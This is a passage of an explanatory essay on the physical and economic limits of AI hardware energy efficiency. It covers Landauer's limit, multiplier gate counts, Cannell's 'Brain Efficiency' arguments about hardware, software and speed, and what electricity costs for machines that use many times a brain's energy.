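Forethought accepts this figure for current technology but estimates that a different technology could far exceed it. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above Forethought's figure of 10¹³ for today's chips.

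*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* gives a much smaller figure, about three orders of magnitude, because it counts transistor switches instead of whole operations. A transistor on a 2020 chip used 1,175 times the Landauer limit per switch. But at 10¹³ operations per joule, one operation uses as much energy as about 30,000 such switches. Improving only the switch could therefore improve efficiency by up to about three orders of magnitude. An improvement of 6.5 orders would also require doing each operation with about 10 erasures instead of thousands of switches.

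An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has roughly 350 gates, and most of them lose information, so ten erasures is too few. With one erasure per gate, the efficiency limit is about 5 orders of magnitude above today's chips. The note presents 6.5 orders of magnitude as the limit for irreversible computing, but reaching it would require at least some reversible computing inside the multiplier.

### Speed, size and the price of energy

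Cannell is the main critic of large estimates like these. In *Brain Efficiency* he argued that if brains were six orders of magnitude from the physical limit, chips could keep improving by six orders of magnitude after AI matched the brain. He put that at perhaps two decades of progress, which AI might compress into much less time. If brains are already near the limit, matching them would use up most of the available improvement and leave AI little room for a sudden leap. His argument concerns hardware, but Forethought expects most of the gain to come from software.

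Cannell based his view of software on scaling laws. He thought intelligence depends mostly on how many possible solutions a learner has explored, which in turn depends on how much computation went into training. He believed clever design can't replace that computation, so he expected the biggest advantage of digital minds to be speed.

Cannell preferred a smaller, faster model because he thought the human brain was far too large for its data by Chinchilla's standard. Davidson and Houlden use the same comparison as evidence that software could improve a lot. Cannell's reading is hard to reconcile with his claim that little room is left for improvement, because a smaller model that needed thousands of times less computation to learn as much as a brain would be a gain in training efficiency.

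Cannell's opponent in the forum debate thought a machine three times larger than a human brain might gain new abilities by working with more ideas at once. Cannell answered that GPT-4 probably didn't have the human limit on working memory and that the difference hadn't seemed to matter much. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4's many other shortcomings could have hidden any benefit.

His case for speed also has a problem. By his own analysis, 1,000 GPUs can run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at human speed but can't run one copy 1,000 times faster, because each step of thought has to go through all the connections. He expected large speed gains only from chips that store data and compute in the same place, as the brain does. Smaller models can already produce text faster than people talk, so how soon speed becomes important depends on how large a model has to be.

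Other readers of *Brain Efficiency* thought energy efficiency was the wrong thing to measure. One argued that nobody would care if a machine used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as von Neumann, provided it was smarter than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. The reader said energy made up less than 10 percent of the cost of computing, so developers would buy more. Cannell replied that a machine a billion times less efficient than a brain would be too expensive to train. The reader answered that nobody designs AI systems for "cheese efficiency", even though an AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would also be impractical.

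Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the cost of buying an H100 chip and running it for four years, before cooling and buildings. Running all year at its full 700 watts, the chip uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip sold for around $25,000 to $30,000.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because both accepted that a thousandfold disadvantage in energy would be tolerable and a billionfold one would not. The largest tolerable disadvantage can be roughly estimated from the price of electricity.

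| Energy use compared with a 20-watt brain | Power | Electricity for a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 kilowatts | $1,400 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kilowatts | $14,000 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kilowatts | $140,000 |
| A billion times | 20 gigawatts | $14 billion |

A company could easily afford the first two for a machine that did a skilled researcher's work. At 10,000 times, the electricity alone would cost about as much as a well-paid employee, and Cannell thought AI would stop being competitive at roughly this point. A machine as capable as von Neumann would be worth far more than that, so AI that did exceptional work could stay competitive at a much higher multiple.

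Energy matters more in determining how many such machines the world can run. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Beyond that, running more machines would require new power stations or less energy per machine. A billion machines would need 20 terawatts at 20 kilowatts each, several times the world's present electricity supply, but 20 gigawatts at 20 watts each.
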